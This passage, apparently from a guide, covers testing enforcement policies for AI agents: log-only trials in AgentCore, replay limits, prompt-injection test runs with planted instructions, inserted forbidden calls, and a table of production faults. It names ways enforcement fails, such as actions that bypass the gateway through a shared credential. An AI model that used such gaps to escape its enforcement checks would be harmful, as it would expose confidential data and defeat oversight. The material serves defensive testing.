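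A replay's predictions also hold only if nothing else changes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its prompt, it abandoned more runs than the replay predicted. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs. Ray points out more generally that once blocking affects later proposals, logs from an agent without a gate may not show the true trade-off between safety and lost work.

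People also adapt, and if staff have learned to send certain emails by hand, those emails won't be in the agent's log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises this problem for systems that allocate work to agents, and recommends a shadow run and then a small live trial before wider use.

### Log-only mode in AgentCore

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes AgentCore's built-in shadow run, which can be set for individual policies. The gateway evaluates a log-only policy on every real request and records the result, but only active policies decide whether the request goes ahead. A separate setting switches off enforcement of every policy in the policy engine, so a company that confuses the two could remove its existing protection.

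`LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests on which a log-only policy fired, and `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those where the decision would have changed had the policy been active. A long run of zero flips means the policy wouldn't block current traffic, provided `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, which counts partial evaluations, is also near zero. The trial should include the end of a month, when payroll and many invoices arrive together.

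Counting flips can exaggerate the effect of a spending cap. Suppose Ana pays $8,000, $4,000 and $1,000 in one day under a log-only cap of $10,000. An active cap would refuse the second payment and allow the third, for a total of $9,000. In log-only mode, the second payment goes through and stays in the total, so the third also counts as a flip. A replay can avoid this by leaving the payments it refuses out of its rebuilt total.

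Log-only mode is better for testing a new condition or time limit than a new key. Log-only and active policies share the request's session identifier, so testing a user key this way would also change the identifier for the company's live rules. Replaying the company's own log is a safer way to test a key. Adding a history-dependent policy ends open sessions, and AWS mentions no exception for log-only policies, so the company should start a log-only trial when few sessions are open.

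### What a pass establishes

Suppose the agent completes 100 tasks with planted instructions and leaks nothing. This is useful evidence about the whole system, and only runs like these show how much ordinary work the agent can still do. But if the model never proposed the forbidden email, the enforcement point had nothing to block, and it might fail with the next model. Starting conditions also affect the results. In a relay of two agents, Zhao and colleagues measured harm in 11.5% of live runs. When they tested the second agent alone, the rate was 17.8% from a clean start and about 11.8% from the state that the first agent left. A test of a subagent should therefore begin with the files and history that its parent would leave.

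The tester can insert the forbidden call directly, as Muruaga did in tests of the Agentic Principal Chain, so that the test doesn't depend on the model making the call. The tester should first run each attack without enforcement. Some of Muruaga's inserted calls failed even then, because the agent had not yet read the data that the attack needed, and blocking a call that would have failed anyway proves little. Those tests inserted calls at a single point, so they didn't cover attackers who spread calls over many turns or adapt to refusals. For the confidentiality rule, the tester can insert the email at every position after the payroll read, though this still covers only the calls that someone thought to insert.

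Analyzing a policy means checking whether it allows any forbidden sequence. In their evaluation of Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues first checked whether the policy ruled out a tool that the attack needed. They then tried the benchmark's known attack, if there was one, and had an adversarial agent search for another route. They judged the remaining cases by hand, since a failed search doesn't prove that no route exists.

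The company's rules are simple enough to check exhaustively. Two confidentiality states, 11 spending totals (zero to $10,000 in steps of $1,000) and four states for one invoice (not approved, approved, withdrawn and paid) give 2 × 11 × 4 = 88 combinations, and a program can try every action in each. Refunds complicate this because they reduce the spending total. Ray proves that some basic questions about a policy are decidable when caps only count upwards, but undecidable in general when a policy has two counters that can also decrease.

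A proof covers the policy but not the software around it, as the fault in the benchmark code for the four-rule taint policy showed. Analysis also relies on every call passing through the enforcement point and every label being correct.

The most serious gap is an event that never reached the log. Suppose an old script uses the agent's credential to copy the payroll file into a shared folder without going through the gateway. The log contains no confidential read, so a replay treats the inserted email as harmless. The analysis is correct for the logged events, but the log is incomplete. Muruaga's system refuses every action when it can't reach its evidence store, which prevents gaps for actions that pass through the gateway but not for those that bypass it.

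The company can look for events missing from the enforcement log by comparing it with records the gateway doesn't produce, such as the file server's access log, the mail server's list of sent messages and the bank statement. If the file server shows 1,000 confidential reads by the agent's account and the enforcement log shows 990, somebody has to find the route the other ten took. Testers can also open a marked file through every route they know and check that each attempt appears in the enforcement log. Neither method would catch a salary that Ben mentions to Ana on the phone and that she then types into a prompt.

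### Symptoms in production

| Symptom | Likely cause in the window | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's payments exceed $10,000 in a day, but no session does | The session is the grouping key | Keep one total per user in a shared store |
| Spending totals fall to zero after a rule change | The change ended the open sessions | Rebuild the totals from the event log before payments resume |
| The agent can email suppliers again a day after reading the payroll file | The read has passed the 24-hour maximum | Store "exposed" separately until the agent can no longer use the data |
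| Ana approves a payment and the gateway still refuses it | No policy permits the approval tool, so the gateway recorded an error instead of a response; or the response wasn't yet in the history | Permit the approval tool, and wait for its response before paying |
| A limit of three transfers stops the third | The count includes the current request | Block when the count exceeds three |
| Ben's payments use up Ana's limit | Both appear under one shared credential | Pass each person's authenticated identity to the gateway |
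| The company pays one invoice twice | Two sessions or gateways hold copies of the same approval | Use up approvals on one server per invoice |
| Nearly every session starts as "untrusted" | Tainted notes spread through memory | Review useful notes, and read outside mail in separate subagents |
| A subagent's calls have no earlier history | A component between gateway and agent dropped the identity token | Make that component forward the token |
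| History-dependent rules fail on every request to a new gateway | The gateway's role lacks permission to obtain the identity token | Grant the permission and repeat the invariance tests |
| The bank or file server shows actions that the log lacks | Some route bypasses the enforcement point | Close the route or send it through the gateway, then correct the stored state |
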